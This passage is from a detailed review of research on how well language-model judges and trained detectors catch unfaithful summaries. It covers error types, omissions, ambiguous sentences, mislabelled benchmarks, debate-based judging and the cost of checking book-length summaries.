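Replacing "limited" with "abundant" reverses the meaning as completely as adding "not", so how much an edit changes the meaning can't fully explain which errors detectors miss. Negations may stand out more because summaries seldom report what didn't happen.

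The advantage on negations may also come partly from other errors in the same summaries. Of the unfaithful summaries, 78% had a changed entity, 48% an antonym, 22% an invented fact and 18% a negation. If these types occurred independently, a summary with a negation would contain about 2.5 types of error, and one with a changed entity about 1.9. The labels are also imperfect, because GPT-4 assigned most of them. One published example of an "invented fact" changes "forced to delete TikTok" to "not required to delete TikTok", which could just as well count as a negation.

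### One error or several

Detectors' average balanced accuracy on SummEdits was about 15 points higher for summaries with four types of edit than for those with one. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 81.0% with one type to 83.0% with two, 92.0% with three and 94.3% with four.

If every group was compared with the same faithful summaries, the false alarm rate stayed constant, so a 15-point rise in balanced accuracy means a 30-point rise in recall. Under the same assumption, GPT-4 caught at most 73.4% of the summaries with one error type. Its balanced accuracy was 94.3% on summaries with four types, which is possible only if it accepted at least 88.6% of the faithful ones, and 81.0% on summaries with one type.

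Summaries with a single error are probably the more realistic test. Errors in VeriGray seemed to occur independently, so a good writer's summary will usually contain at most one error.

Thorat and colleagues made their benchmark harder by limiting each summary to one small edit and excluding edits that changed a date or number or swapped in an antonym. They tested more than 20 models, and every one accepted the same 60 of the 2,121 unfaithful summaries. If the models had missed errors independently, at their measured rates, there should have been no summaries that all of them accepted. A second model will therefore often miss what the first one missed.

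The researchers read the 60 summaries and found three kinds of error: information with no basis in the document, wrong inferences, and slight shifts in meaning. They had already removed changed dates and antonyms, so this doesn't show that the three kinds are harder to detect than those.

### Errors in summaries of conversations

*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) collected errors that five language models made when summarizing one topic from an interview or a city council meeting. Professional annotators checked 3,966 summary sentences, and the researchers sorted the unfaithful ones into seven types.

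| Type | What the summary said | What the source said |
|---|---|---|
| New information | President Obama called for procurement reforms | Nothing about such a call |
| Wrong reference | The current fleet is over budget | The planned replacement fleet is over budget |
| Opinion as fact | Airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves | A travel expert thinks so |
| Wrong inference | Three carmakers will cut 300,000 jobs | Their cuts add up to 100,000 |
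| Wrong tense or certainty | A ruling has let students graduate | The ruling could let them graduate |
| Contradiction | Experts disagree that weather is beyond airlines' control | They don't disagree |
| Shift in meaning | A trial is set to begin | It is set to resume |

All the detectors did fairly well at catching new information, though GPT-3.5 caught only about half of it. Tang and colleagues thought that unfamiliar names and events made these errors easier to notice. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 caught far fewer of the other six types of error than small programs trained to compare a summary with its source.

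GPT-4 also missed a larger share of the unfaithful sentences when they were about main topics. In summaries of interviews, it missed 69% of these, but only 34% of those about topics that the speakers barely discussed. For council meetings, the figures were 46% and 13%. Most writers invented more information when they had little material to summarize, which probably explains much of the difference. When they had plenty, more of their errors were distortions of what the speakers had said.

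The small programs' advantage on every error type is weak evidence that they are better detectors, because a detector that flags more sentences will catch more errors of every type. One of them, AlignScore, missed 38% of the unfaithful sentences about main topics in interviews, but it also flagged 24% of the faithful ones. GPT-4 flagged only 1.4% of the faithful ones, and it had the higher balanced accuracy in most of the comparisons.

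GPT-4 also did better when it checked one sentence at a time. For summaries of main topics in council meetings, its balanced accuracy was 74.7% when the researchers combined its judgments of individual sentences and 56.6% when it judged each summary as a whole. A small distortion is probably easier to overlook when the sentences around it are correct.

These results come from 2023 models, and the labels may favour obvious errors. The annotators at first agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.34 to 0.42. The researchers then removed labels they considered unjustified, but they don't describe searching for errors the annotators had missed.

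### True statements that the source doesn't contain

Information that is not in the article is much harder to detect in a summary when it is true. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, added short descriptions to faithful news summaries. Some were true, such as calling Belfast "a city of the United Kingdom", and others were false, such as calling it "a city in America". Neither description was in the article, so both made the summary unfaithful.

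The judging models had to say whether each summary was faithful to the article and whether it was true. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o got both answers right for 95% of the summaries with false additions but only 41% of those with true additions. The 41% fell to 22% when the researchers asked the model to think step by step.

A judge can get a pair of answers wrong without missing the error, by correctly calling a summary unfaithful and then wrongly calling it untrue. Qi and colleagues examined 30 mistakes that GPT-4o made with the step-by-step prompt. In 63% of them, it had accepted the summary as faithful, either because it relied on its own knowledge or treated the addition as part of the article. If that sample is representative, GPT-4o accepted about half of all true additions.

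In one case, a summary described Scotland as a "home nation of the United Kingdom", which was not in the source. GPT-4o noticed the addition but wrongly judged it by whether it was true instead of whether the source supported it. It called the phrase "factual but irrelevant" and concluded that the summary was faithful.

Larger models didn't solve the problem. The table shows how often four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, gave the right pair of answers with the simple prompt.

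| Model size (parameters) | True additions | False additions | Faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.7% | 91.2% | 63.3% |
| 14 billion | 40.9% | 79.0% | 66.1% |
| 32 billion | 19.0% | 97.1% | 81.7% |
| 72 billion | 18.4% | 94.2% | 76.0% |

A judge that ignored the article and checked only whether the summary was true would score 0%, 100% and 100%. The two larger models came closer to that pattern than the two smaller ones. Greater knowledge of the world probably helped them reject false additions but also made true ones look supported.

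Qi and colleagues got better results by splitting each summary into claims, comparing each claim with a passage from the article, and only then looking up background knowledge. This raised the largest Qwen model's score on true additions to 48.1% but lowered its score on faithful summaries to 51.5%.

Every addition in this test was a short description after a name, and the models date from 2024. But GPT-5 showed the same weakness in VeriGray, where it accepted most of the sentences that needed outside knowledge.

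### Missing content and misleading emphasis

Most tests of faithfulness ignore omissions, but an omission can mislead readers. If an accurate note leaves out a patient's allergy, a nurse who reads it may assume the patient has none.

Models can struggle to find missing text even when they have the complete version for comparison. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing. The F1 score falls when a model overlooks a missing line or lists one that is still there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 95% on number sequences and 87% on poems, but 31% on code changes.

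The researchers also had three models look for lines inserted into poems. All three scored nearly 99.5%, while their scores for removed lines ranged from 30% to 74%. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter* and would stand out in most poems.

Two other results suggest that the gap itself is hard to notice. The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, and much better when a marker showed where each missing line had been. Fu and colleagues proposed that models miss gaps because their attention mechanism links pieces of text to one another, and a gap contains no text to link to.

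Checking summaries is harder, because the checker must also decide whether the missing content mattered. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on this task using clinical notes based on consultation transcripts. They paired complete notes with versions that had one error, which was an omission in 293 pairs and an added or altered statement in 202. The researchers' company uses LLM judges in production.

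The first test measured how often a judge rated the flawed note below the complete one. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 50%. Eight versions of a judge scored 79% to 94% on added or altered statements and 50% to 63% on omissions. Four of the eight were told to check only faithfulness, so ignoring omissions was correct. The other four were also told to check completeness, but they scored only 54% to 63% on omissions.

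The best of these judges did somewhat better when the missing fact was critical (68%) than when it was peripheral (57%). It did no better than chance (53%) when the fact had been removed from its main place in the note but still appeared elsewhere. The reader could still find the information there, so some of those misses would do little harm.

In practice, a judge is given one note, with no complete version to compare it with. The table shows how often four methods flagged both notes with an omission and complete notes.

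| Method | Notes with an omission | Complete notes | Balanced accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% | 54% |
| Average of eight scores for faithfulness and completeness | 8.3% | 6.5% | 51% |
| List the transcript's facts, then look for each one in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 61% |
| The same procedure in one prompt, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | 65% |

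Rewording the instructions or asking for more votes mostly changed how often the judges flagged notes, not how well they told the two kinds apart. Listing the facts first replaced a vague question about what was missing with a series of specific ones. Even so, the best method missed 63% of the notes with an omission. Fox and colleagues also chose the cut-offs for the last two methods after seeing the results.

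The eight ordinary judges also answered without reasoning first. A judge from Google's Gemini family, whose reasoning couldn't be turned off, caught about 20% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of at most 3.6%. Current models that reason before answering may therefore do better than the first two rows suggest.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of planted errors and about the same share of planted omissions. The task was different, so the result doesn't show that the physicians would have beaten the judges on these notes.

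Misleading emphasis is even harder to test. A summary of the pool story might say only that Ana Reis voted against closing a pool where about 200 children have lessons each week. The source supports every word, but a reader would learn nothing about the repair bill and might think opposition to the closure was the main news. A detector that checks sentences one by one would accept this summary. None of the benchmarks described here measures emphasis directly, and Tang and colleagues deliberately left out errors that span more than one sentence.

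### What the missed errors have in common

The errors that detectors miss tend to leave nothing in the summary that looks out of place. A wrong month or a wrong reference uses words from the source, and a true fact added to the summary matches information from the model's training. An omission leaves no words to check. Some errors within a sentence are also small omissions. For example, a summary can present an opinion as fact by dropping "the expert thinks", or a possibility as an event by dropping "could".

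This helps explain why the studies seem to disagree about invented information. It was among the easier errors to detect in SummEdits and TofuEval, but it was one of the three kinds that every model missed in the test by Thorat and colleagues. An invented detail is easy to notice when it is strange but not when it is plausible, so the type of error alone doesn't determine how hard it is to detect.

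The results on model size also conflict. Newer and larger models generally did better on SummEdits, where most edits made the summary false, but the larger Qwen models did worse on true additions. Both results make sense if models partly judge whether a statement is true when they should be judging whether the source supports it.

The evidence suggests that models readily report omissions but can't reliably tell when an omission matters. Most of the critiques that OpenAI's models wrote in 2022 were about missing content, and 15% of the faulty explanations that Thorat and colleagues analysed cited missing details when the task was to find a factual error. Yet the judges of clinical notes could barely detect omissions, and the yes-or-no judge that checked completeness flagged nearly a third of the complete notes.

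## Summaries that can be judged either way

Some of the errors that detectors seem to miss aren't clearly errors. When a detector disagrees with a human label, the detector may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or both verdicts may be defensible. People label the same summary differently for three main reasons:

- *A sentence has two readings.* "The council voted to close the Mill Street pool in March" probably means that the pool will close in March. It could also mean that the vote took place in March, which the news item doesn't say.
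- *The limit on outside knowledge is unclear.* A football report and its summary use different names for the same club, "United" and "Red Devils". A fan will accept the summary, but a reader who doesn't know the nickname may call it unsupported.
- *Someone made a mistake.* An annotator who reads too quickly may accept summary B, which wrongly says the pool closes in June.

Clearer wording would fix the first problem and a clearer rule the second. Only the third calls for a corrected label.

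### Sentences with two readings

Koupaee and colleagues call a summary *ambiguous* if it has several correct interpretations in the context of its document, and these lead to opposite verdicts on faithfulness. In their main example, a news article reports that Angela Merkel said Europe could no longer fully depend on others, after Donald Trump had refused to recommit to the Paris climate deal. According to the summary, she said this after Trump's "comments on climate change and Brexit". The phrase has two possible structures:

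- after [Trump's comments on climate change] and [Brexit], which is faithful
- after Trump's comments on [climate change and Brexit], which is unfaithful, because the article doesn't report him commenting on Brexit

The source can be ambiguous too. In one FaithBench passage, Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary described this as Syrian airspace. All the original annotators called the summary's sentence clearly unfaithful. Ding and colleagues relabelled it as ambiguous because the verdict depends on what "its" refers to. It is unlikely to refer to Syria, but the case shows that unanimous labels don't rule out a second reading.

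Koupaee and colleagues distinguish 16 types of ambiguity, most of them in three groups. Professional linguists looked for these types in 770 sentences from summaries of city council meetings, and 131 (17%) received a final label of ambiguous.

| Group | What happens | Share of ambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | The summary draws a conclusion that the source doesn't state | 29% |
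| Meaning | A phrase is vague, or has two structures or senses | 29% |
| Context | The summary drops needed context or merges separate points | 34% |

The 17% is much higher than the share of ambiguous sentences in VeriGray, which was under 1%. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. Only 5 of the meeting sentences had two possible structures, as in the Merkel example, and 11 had a word with two senses. The linguists were also told to mark anything that made a sentence hard to check, which is broader than having two correct readings.

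In one example from the instructions, a summary of a report about a street festival said that some streets would be closed. The researchers considered this a valid deduction, but marked it as ambiguous because a checker would not find the statement in the source. In another example, a council had approved more money for libraries and postponed a decision on longer park hours. The summary said the council had extended library hours, which is wrong and would be unfaithful under VeriGray's rules.

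The linguists also often disagreed about which sentences were ambiguous. Their initial kappa was about 0.40, and it reached 0.73 only after two experts had reviewed every case.

### Judges with assigned views

Koupaee and colleagues noticed that models can explain errors they would otherwise miss if someone tells them that the summary is unfaithful. But a model that hears this about a faithful summary may come up with an objection anyway. The researchers therefore had models argue both sides:

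1. Four copies of a model receive the document, the summary and a list of rules, such as that omissions don't count as errors. The chat history shows two of them as having already called the summary faithful and two as having called it unfaithful, whatever the truth.
2. The copies argue for up to three rounds and can change their minds. The debate ends early if they all agree.
3. If they still disagree, further copies read the arguments in different orders and decide by majority vote.

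A version that uses more compute runs three separate debates and takes the majority verdict. The table shows balanced accuracy with Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024.

| Summaries of | Single judge | Debate without assigned views | Debate with assigned views | Three debates with assigned views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council meetings | 68.2% | 69.1% | 75.1% | 77.4% |
| Interviews | 56.2% | 63.1% | 66.6% | 70.6% |
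| CNN articles | 60.2% | 60.3% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| BBC articles (XSum) | 68.1% | 70.2% | 75.1% | 74.7% |

The assigned views mattered more than the debate on three of the four sets, but they also led to many false flags. Judging from the published rates, the meeting set had 98 unfaithful and 168 faithful summaries. Without assigned views, the debate caught 41 of the unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 6 of the faithful ones. With assigned views, it caught 72 and wrongly flagged 42, adding 31 correct flags and 36 false ones. Three debates gave a better balance, catching 66 and wrongly flagging 21.

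Much of the improvement from a single debate may come from making the judges stricter. The single judge caught only 43% of the unfaithful meeting summaries and wrongly flagged 7% of the faithful ones, so it was very lenient. Signal detection theory has a measure, d′, that separates how well a judge tells two groups apart from how readily it objects:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. For the meeting summaries, d′ is about 1.3 for both the single judge and the single debate, and 1.6 for three debates. For the interviews, it is 1.1 for the single judge, 1.0 for the single debate and 1.2 for three debates. A single judge with stricter instructions might therefore have done about as well as one debate, though Koupaee and colleagues didn't test this.

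The verdicts also depended on how many judges started on each side. With three debates on the interview summaries, an even split gave 14% false alarms and missed 45% of the unfaithful summaries. When three of five judges started from "unfaithful", false alarms rose to 23% and misses fell to 37%. When three of five started from "faithful", false alarms fell to 4% and misses rose to 72%. The texts were the same each time, so a single arbitrary assignment changed many verdicts.

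Some of the false alarms were probably defensible readings. When the researchers removed the ambiguous sentences from the meeting set, false alarms and misses both fell, and agreement with the human labels rose for every method. The debates' false alarm rate also moved closer to that of the other methods. These results don't prove that ambiguity caused the original mistakes, because the ambiguous sentences may simply have been harder to check.

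A model that read the arguments from the debates could also tell ambiguous sentences from clear ones, with a balanced accuracy of 71.4%. Asking a model for a verdict 41 times and treating a near-even split as a sign of ambiguity gave 52.0%, barely better than guessing. A model can apparently give the same answer repeatedly about a sentence that people read in two ways.

### How much outside knowledge to allow

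Unclear rules about how much outside knowledge a summary may use seem to cause more disagreement than sentences that can be read two ways. In VeriGray, 9% of summary sentences needed outside knowledge to verify. For one of them, the source mentioned the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary gave the year as 2014. FaithBench's annotators had all accepted that sentence, but Ding and colleagues put it in their separate class for outside knowledge.

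In this kind of disagreement, true additions tend to be counted as errors. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) measured the effect on a set of model answers. Labels based on faithfulness marked 52.9% of the factually correct answers as hallucinations. Removing the extra details from the answers lowered the figure to 23.2%. Faithfulness and factual correctness are both valid standards, but a benchmark that doesn't specify which one it uses will count some correct verdicts as mistakes.

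Summaries that can be judged either way affect a detector's score. *AMRFact* (2023) examined 50 news summaries that its detector had accepted as faithful but that were labeled "unfaithful". Annotation mistakes were the largest group, at 30%. Another 14 summaries contained information that wasn't in the article, which was true in 8 of them.

### Labels that are wrong

Laban and colleagues concluded that at least 6% of the news summaries in the AggreFact collection had the wrong label. GPT-4 had objected to 101 summaries labeled "consistent". An annotator read its explanations and judged that 80 of them correctly described at least one error, though some also included invalid objections.

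That is a minimum, because they checked only summaries that GPT-4 had rejected and people had accepted. They would not have found an error that both had missed or a faithful summary that both had rejected.

Such mistakes arise partly because people seem to judge a summary by its overall impression. Under a strict rule, a single unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, but an annotator may accept a summary that is mostly right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested this by having five open models judge every sentence separately. They then combined the verdicts by taking either the lowest, as the strict rule requires, or the average. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the average than with the lowest for all five models. On the other two, this was true for only three models.

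The researchers also looked at summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the "faithful" summaries, depending on the benchmark. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 (78%) were unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues point out that such labels can distort rankings, because a detector that tolerates small errors will match the labels better than a strict one.

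A second look usually turns up more errors. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled texts separately and then discussed their disagreements. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went from consistent to inconsistent. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied medical answers from chatbots, which people checked for factual errors rather than against a source. Reviewers were sent 834 passages, mostly because the first annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. Medical experts found an error in about 84% of these passages, while the first annotators had marked errors in about 17%. But more review doesn't always lead to agreement. When two medical experts reviewed the same passage, they still disagreed 19% of the time, and professional fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time.

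Asking annotators for reasons can help separate mistakes from differences of opinion. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or a misunderstood instruction. *EVADE* (2025) describes a procedure in which annotators explain their labels, then judge in a second round whether each explanation supports its label. An item is ambiguous if two opposite labels have valid explanations, but if one explanation doesn't support its label, that label was probably a mistake.

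### Cleaning a benchmark

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how much wrong and ambiguous labels affect detectors' scores. They collected 1,749 pairs of documents and statements from 14 benchmarks, several of them based on summaries. Four models judged every pair. When a model disagreed with the human label, another model checked whether the first model's reasoning was complete and sound. Two of the researchers reviewed each of the 344 cases that remained.

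They found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous cases and 68 mistakes by the models. Again, about four in five well-argued objections pointed to a problem with the label. In 38% of the ambiguous cases, the document gave incomplete or indirect information, such as a surname where the statement had a full name. Another 30% had unclear language, 20% needed outside knowledge, and 10% depended on rounding.

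The researchers then corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases. The table shows macro-F1 scores and ranks among nine detectors.

| Detector | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen2.5 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
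| Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

Every detector's score rose by about 8 to 13 points, though none had improved. The increase is about what the cleaning alone should produce. If the original labels had counted o1 as wrong in all 276 problem cases, its accuracy would have risen from about 73% to 87%.

MiniCheck's fall may be partly due to how Seo and colleagues chose the cases to review. They reviewed only cases in which a general-purpose model had disagreed with the label, so other general-purpose models were likely to benefit. MiniCheck isn't a general-purpose model, and nobody reviewed its disagreements with the labels in the same way. The ranking leaves out the four models used to select the cases, but o1 and Claude probably make many of the same judgments as those models.

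The same problem affects the scores on the ambiguous cases. Judged by the original labels, o1 scored 9.4 and MiniCheck 30.9, both far below chance. Seo and colleagues suggested that the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently. But these cases were in the set because models had disagreed with their labels, so similar models were bound to score badly.

This selection may also explain why the corrections went in the opposite direction from those in the earlier AggreFact check. Among the CNN summaries, the number labelled "faithful" rose from 47 to 62, and the number labelled "unfaithful" fell from 47 to 21. Laban and colleagues had looked for and found errors that people had missed. The models used by Seo and colleagues were probably more lenient, so they mostly exposed labels that were too strict.

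### Dropping, labelling or keeping borderline cases

Researchers should correct clear mistakes however they handle borderline cases. They can drop the borderline cases, give them their own label or keep every annotator's opinion. The choice can change a detector's score considerably.

Suppose a detector labels 100 summary sentences "faithful" or "unfaithful". All readers agree on 80 of them, and the detector is right about 72 of those. On each of the other 20, 70% of readers would say "faithful" and 30% "unfaithful", and the detector labels all 20 "faithful".

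| Policy | Detector's score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the borderline sentences | 90% (72 of 80) | Only the clear sentences |
| Give them their own label | 72% (72 of 100) | All sentences, but a yes-or-no detector can't get the borderline ones right |
| Keep every reader's opinion | 86% average agreement | All sentences and the readers' disagreement about them |

If the benchmark used the majority's label instead, the detector would score 92%, and nobody could tell that readers had disagreed about a fifth of the sentences.

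Dropping borderline cases makes labels more reliable and usually raises detectors' scores. This is reasonable for testing whether a detector can find clear errors, which was the purpose of SummEdits. But the results no longer describe ordinary summaries, especially when researchers drop many cases. Before looking for wrong labels, Seo and colleagues had already removed about 42% of their examples because a model considered the statements unclear or unverifiable on their own. In a test of that filter, it kept only 29 of 100 sentences from each of TofuEval's two sets and 15 of 100 from RAGTruth. A sentence such as "This is not considered overpopulation" can be clear in its original context. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels to the original benchmarks.

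*Giving borderline cases their own label* keeps them in the data and shows how common they are. It also lets researchers test whether a detector can recognize when a verdict is uncertain, which current detectors do poorly. The main difficulty is defining the label so that people use it consistently, as the linguists' low initial agreement shows. FaithBench's results showed that scores also depend on whether researchers count the borderline group as faithful, count it as unfaithful or leave it out.

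*Keeping every opinion* describes real readers best, but it is more expensive and gives more complicated results. Even a perfect yes-or-no detector couldn't agree with everyone. In the example, its average agreement would be at most 94%, because it could match only 70% of readers on the borderline sentences. A detector that gives probabilities could do better by reporting a 70% chance that a reader would accept each of those sentences.

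Laban and colleagues used dialogue summaries that three people had each rated from 1 to 5. GPT-4 accepted 2% of the summaries with an average rating of 1.5, 25% of those with 3.0, 54% of those with 4.0 and 88% of those with 5.0. Its single accuracy figure of 68.4% doesn't show this rise in acceptance with the average rating. PaLM 2's verdicts correlated with the average ratings almost as well as GPT-4's (0.57 and 0.58), but its balanced accuracy was only 55.6%, mainly because it accepted too many summaries.

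Averaging readers' ratings hides their disagreement. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 average 3, and so do ratings of 1, 3 and 5. Laban and colleagues preferred yes-or-no labels partly because the differences between ratings are hard to interpret.

According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), assuming one correct label is defensible when annotators' errors mostly depend on the item, for example because it is hard or ambiguous for everyone. When people interpret the same item differently, researchers should preserve the disagreement. For summaries, it is probably most useful to publish every annotator's label and reason, and to report detectors' scores with and without the borderline cases. Other researchers can then apply their own standard, which they can't do with only the final labels.

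## Why checking a summary takes nearly as much work as writing one

Even when all readers would agree on whether a summary is faithful, checking it can take nearly as much work as writing it. Both jobs require reading the source, which is most of the work when the text is long. A short proof that the summary is faithful would make checking much quicker, but faithful summaries usually don't come with one.

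### Proving a flaw and proving there are none

A critic can prove that summary B of the swimming pool story gives the wrong month by quoting the error next to the source's sentence about March. Anyone can compare the two passages in seconds. Saunders and colleagues relied on this when they proposed critiques as a form of help. For example, they noted that verifying a reported bug in a program is easier than finding bugs.

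Showing that a summary has no flaws takes longer:

1. A summary is faithful only if the source supports every claim in it, so a detector can't stop after checking the main one.
2. The support for a claim can be anywhere in the source, or spread across it. A later passage can also overturn an earlier one, for example if the council reverses its vote.
3. The detector therefore has to compare every claim with the whole source. It can stop early only if it finds an error.

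Checking a summary with 20 claims against a source with 300 sentences involves 6,000 possible pairs of claim and sentence. A good reader can skip most of them, but only after reading the source to learn what it says and where, which the writer also had to do.

| Verdict | What proves it |
|---|---|
| A claim contradicts the source | The claim and one conflicting passage |
| A claim has no support | The claim, and a search of the whole source that finds nothing |
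| The whole summary is faithful | Support for every claim, and nothing elsewhere that overturns it |

Some flaws have no short proof either, such as the unsupported building date in summary C. In VeriGray, fabricated sentences were about four times as common as sentences that contradicted the source, so most unfaithful sentences there were the kind that is harder to prove.

Laban and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for wrong labels. They noticed that an annotator could check GPT-4's explanation when it called a summary unfaithful and said why, but when it called a summary faithful, there was no explanation to check, so a person still had to verify the summary by hand.

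In a satisfiability puzzle such as 3-SAT, by contrast, checking an answer can take far less work than finding one. With 20 variables, there are over a million ways to set them to true or false, and perhaps only a few satisfy every condition. But if the puzzle has 80 conditions, 80 quick checks will show whether a proposed setting works. The conditions are already listed, and each one involves only three variables.

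3-SAT puzzles are also hard to solve because correct answers are rare. Checking an answer is much easier than finding one mainly because the checker avoids a long search. A writer of summaries has no such search to do, because faithful summaries are plentiful and the writer can produce one by copying a sentence from the source.

### Choosing what to say

Being able to leave out difficult facts can make a writer much more accurate than a checker. Suppose a model misreads 10% of the facts in a source, but only 2% of the easy ones. If it writes five claims about easy facts, it will get all five right about 90% of the time. If it checks five claims that another writer drew from the whole source, it will read all five facts correctly only about 59% of the time.

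The writer has less freedom when a user asks about a particular topic or wants every important point covered. A cautious writer's summary is also easier for a detector to check, because its claims are about easy facts.

### How much effort checking takes

FRANK is an older collection of news summaries with labelled errors, and its makers estimated that each sample took an annotator 30 minutes. Laban and colleagues needed about 150 hours for all of SummEdits, or under 90 seconds per summary. They estimated that adding a new subject area cost $300 with their method and would have cost $6,000 at FRANK's pace.

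SummEdits was cheaper because an annotator could read a document once and then check many edited summaries against it. Most people who need to check a summary have only one for each document, so they can't reuse their reading this way. The twentyfold saving suggests that most of the work is in reading the document and checking a summary of it for the first time.

Models may also need to reason before they can judge well. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write a short rationale before judging whether a document supports a claim. Its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 78.1%, slightly above that of MiniCheck 7B, a model seven times as large. Without the reasoning step, its accuracy was 57.5%. The training mattered too, because asking the original model to reason step by step made it less accurate.

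*When Verification Fails* (2026) found that models that did very well on existing tests of scientific claims often checked only the most prominent part of a claim and accepted the rest. The tests missed this because their false claims had an error in the prominent part. Zhang and colleagues told their judges to accept a sentence only if the source supported every factual claim in it, and to reject it when in doubt. Such instructions may make a judge stricter without making it check every part, since *When Verification Fails* found that guidance alone didn't solve the problem.

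### Summaries of whole books

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied summaries of 26 recent books, nearly all of them novels. They hired 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure. Five models summarized each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims for the readers to judge. The readers rated 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, 78% of GPT-4's and of GPT-4 Turbo's, 72% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and 69% of those by Mixtral, an open model. Only four of the 130 summaries were faithful throughout.

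Checking five summaries of one book took a reader about 11 hours, or more than five minutes per claim, even though they already knew the story. That time included finding quotations and writing reasons, so only judging whether each claim was faithful would have been quicker. Claims about themes took extra effort. One reader wrote that for claims about style and intent, "an accurate citation would be the whole book". Being vague can therefore make a summary harder to check as well as safer to write. Readers called 38.5% of the summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral vague or generic, but none of Claude's.

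Kim and colleagues then gave two models the full text of seven of the books and asked them to judge 723 claims, one at a time. Claude 3 Opus caught 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims (59%) and wrongly flagged 31 of the 654 faithful ones (5%). GPT-4 Turbo caught 28 and wrongly flagged 48.

Checking also cost much more than writing. Claude wrote its summaries for about $2.50 each. Checking a single claim with Claude cost about $1.50, or roughly $34 for a summary of average length. Most of this difference came from processing the whole book again for every claim. Checking all the claims in one pass would cost about as much as writing the summary, but GPT-4's results on council meetings suggest it would be less accurate.

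About half of the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning to refute. For example, one summary of the novel *Yellowface* said that a character named Patricia confronts June. She never does, but no single passage proves that. The judges seem to have had particular difficulty with claims that required combining several parts of a book. Such claims made up about 75% of the unfaithful claims they missed, compared with 63% of all the unfaithful claims about those seven books.

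Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a book a checker needs in *One Thousand and One Pairs*. For the NoCha benchmark, readers wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims about 67 books, with one true and one false in each pair. In a sample of 121 pairs, one or two sentences from the book were enough to settle 12%, a longer passage was enough for 40%, and 48% required reasoning over the whole book.

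An example on the NoCha website shows why a relevant passage may not be enough to check a claim. The true claim says that a character can't work out what kind of portal a certain key opens. The character can't because the "key" is really a cure for poisoning, which a checker could learn only from another part of the story.

GPT-4o, the best model in the original test, judged both claims correctly in 55.8% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Other readers of the same books agreed with the labels on 148 of 152 single claims. The models averaged 59.8% on pairs that could be settled with one or two sentences of the book and 41.6% on pairs that required the whole book.

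Newer models do better on long texts, but their results vary. *LongNovel* (2026) tested detectors on summaries of Chinese novels and English book chapters. Half of the summaries were faithful. The table shows balanced accuracy by source length in tokens.

| Detector | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
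| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 58.0% |

DeepSeek's model did no worse on longer sources, so the decline isn't inevitable. The scores for the two longest sources could each be off by seven to nine points, because each comes from only 100 summaries. Models had also inserted many of the errors into human-written summaries, sometimes as many as three in one summary, and these may be easier to notice than mistakes a writer makes by accident.

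In *LongNovel*, Llama 3.1 8B failed completely at 64,000 tokens. When asked to judge a summary, it either repeated itself or summarized the novel instead.

Long sources are difficult for writers too. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found faithfulness scores between 0.15 and 0.67 for sentences in book summaries, much lower than for short documents. A checker can't skip the difficult chapters if the summary covers them, so longer texts make both writing and checking harder and don't necessarily widen the gap between them.

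### Finding what a summary leaves out

Checking a summary for omissions is even closer to writing one. To notice that an important fact is missing, a checker has to know what a good summary would include, which means repeating much of the writer's work in deciding which facts matter.

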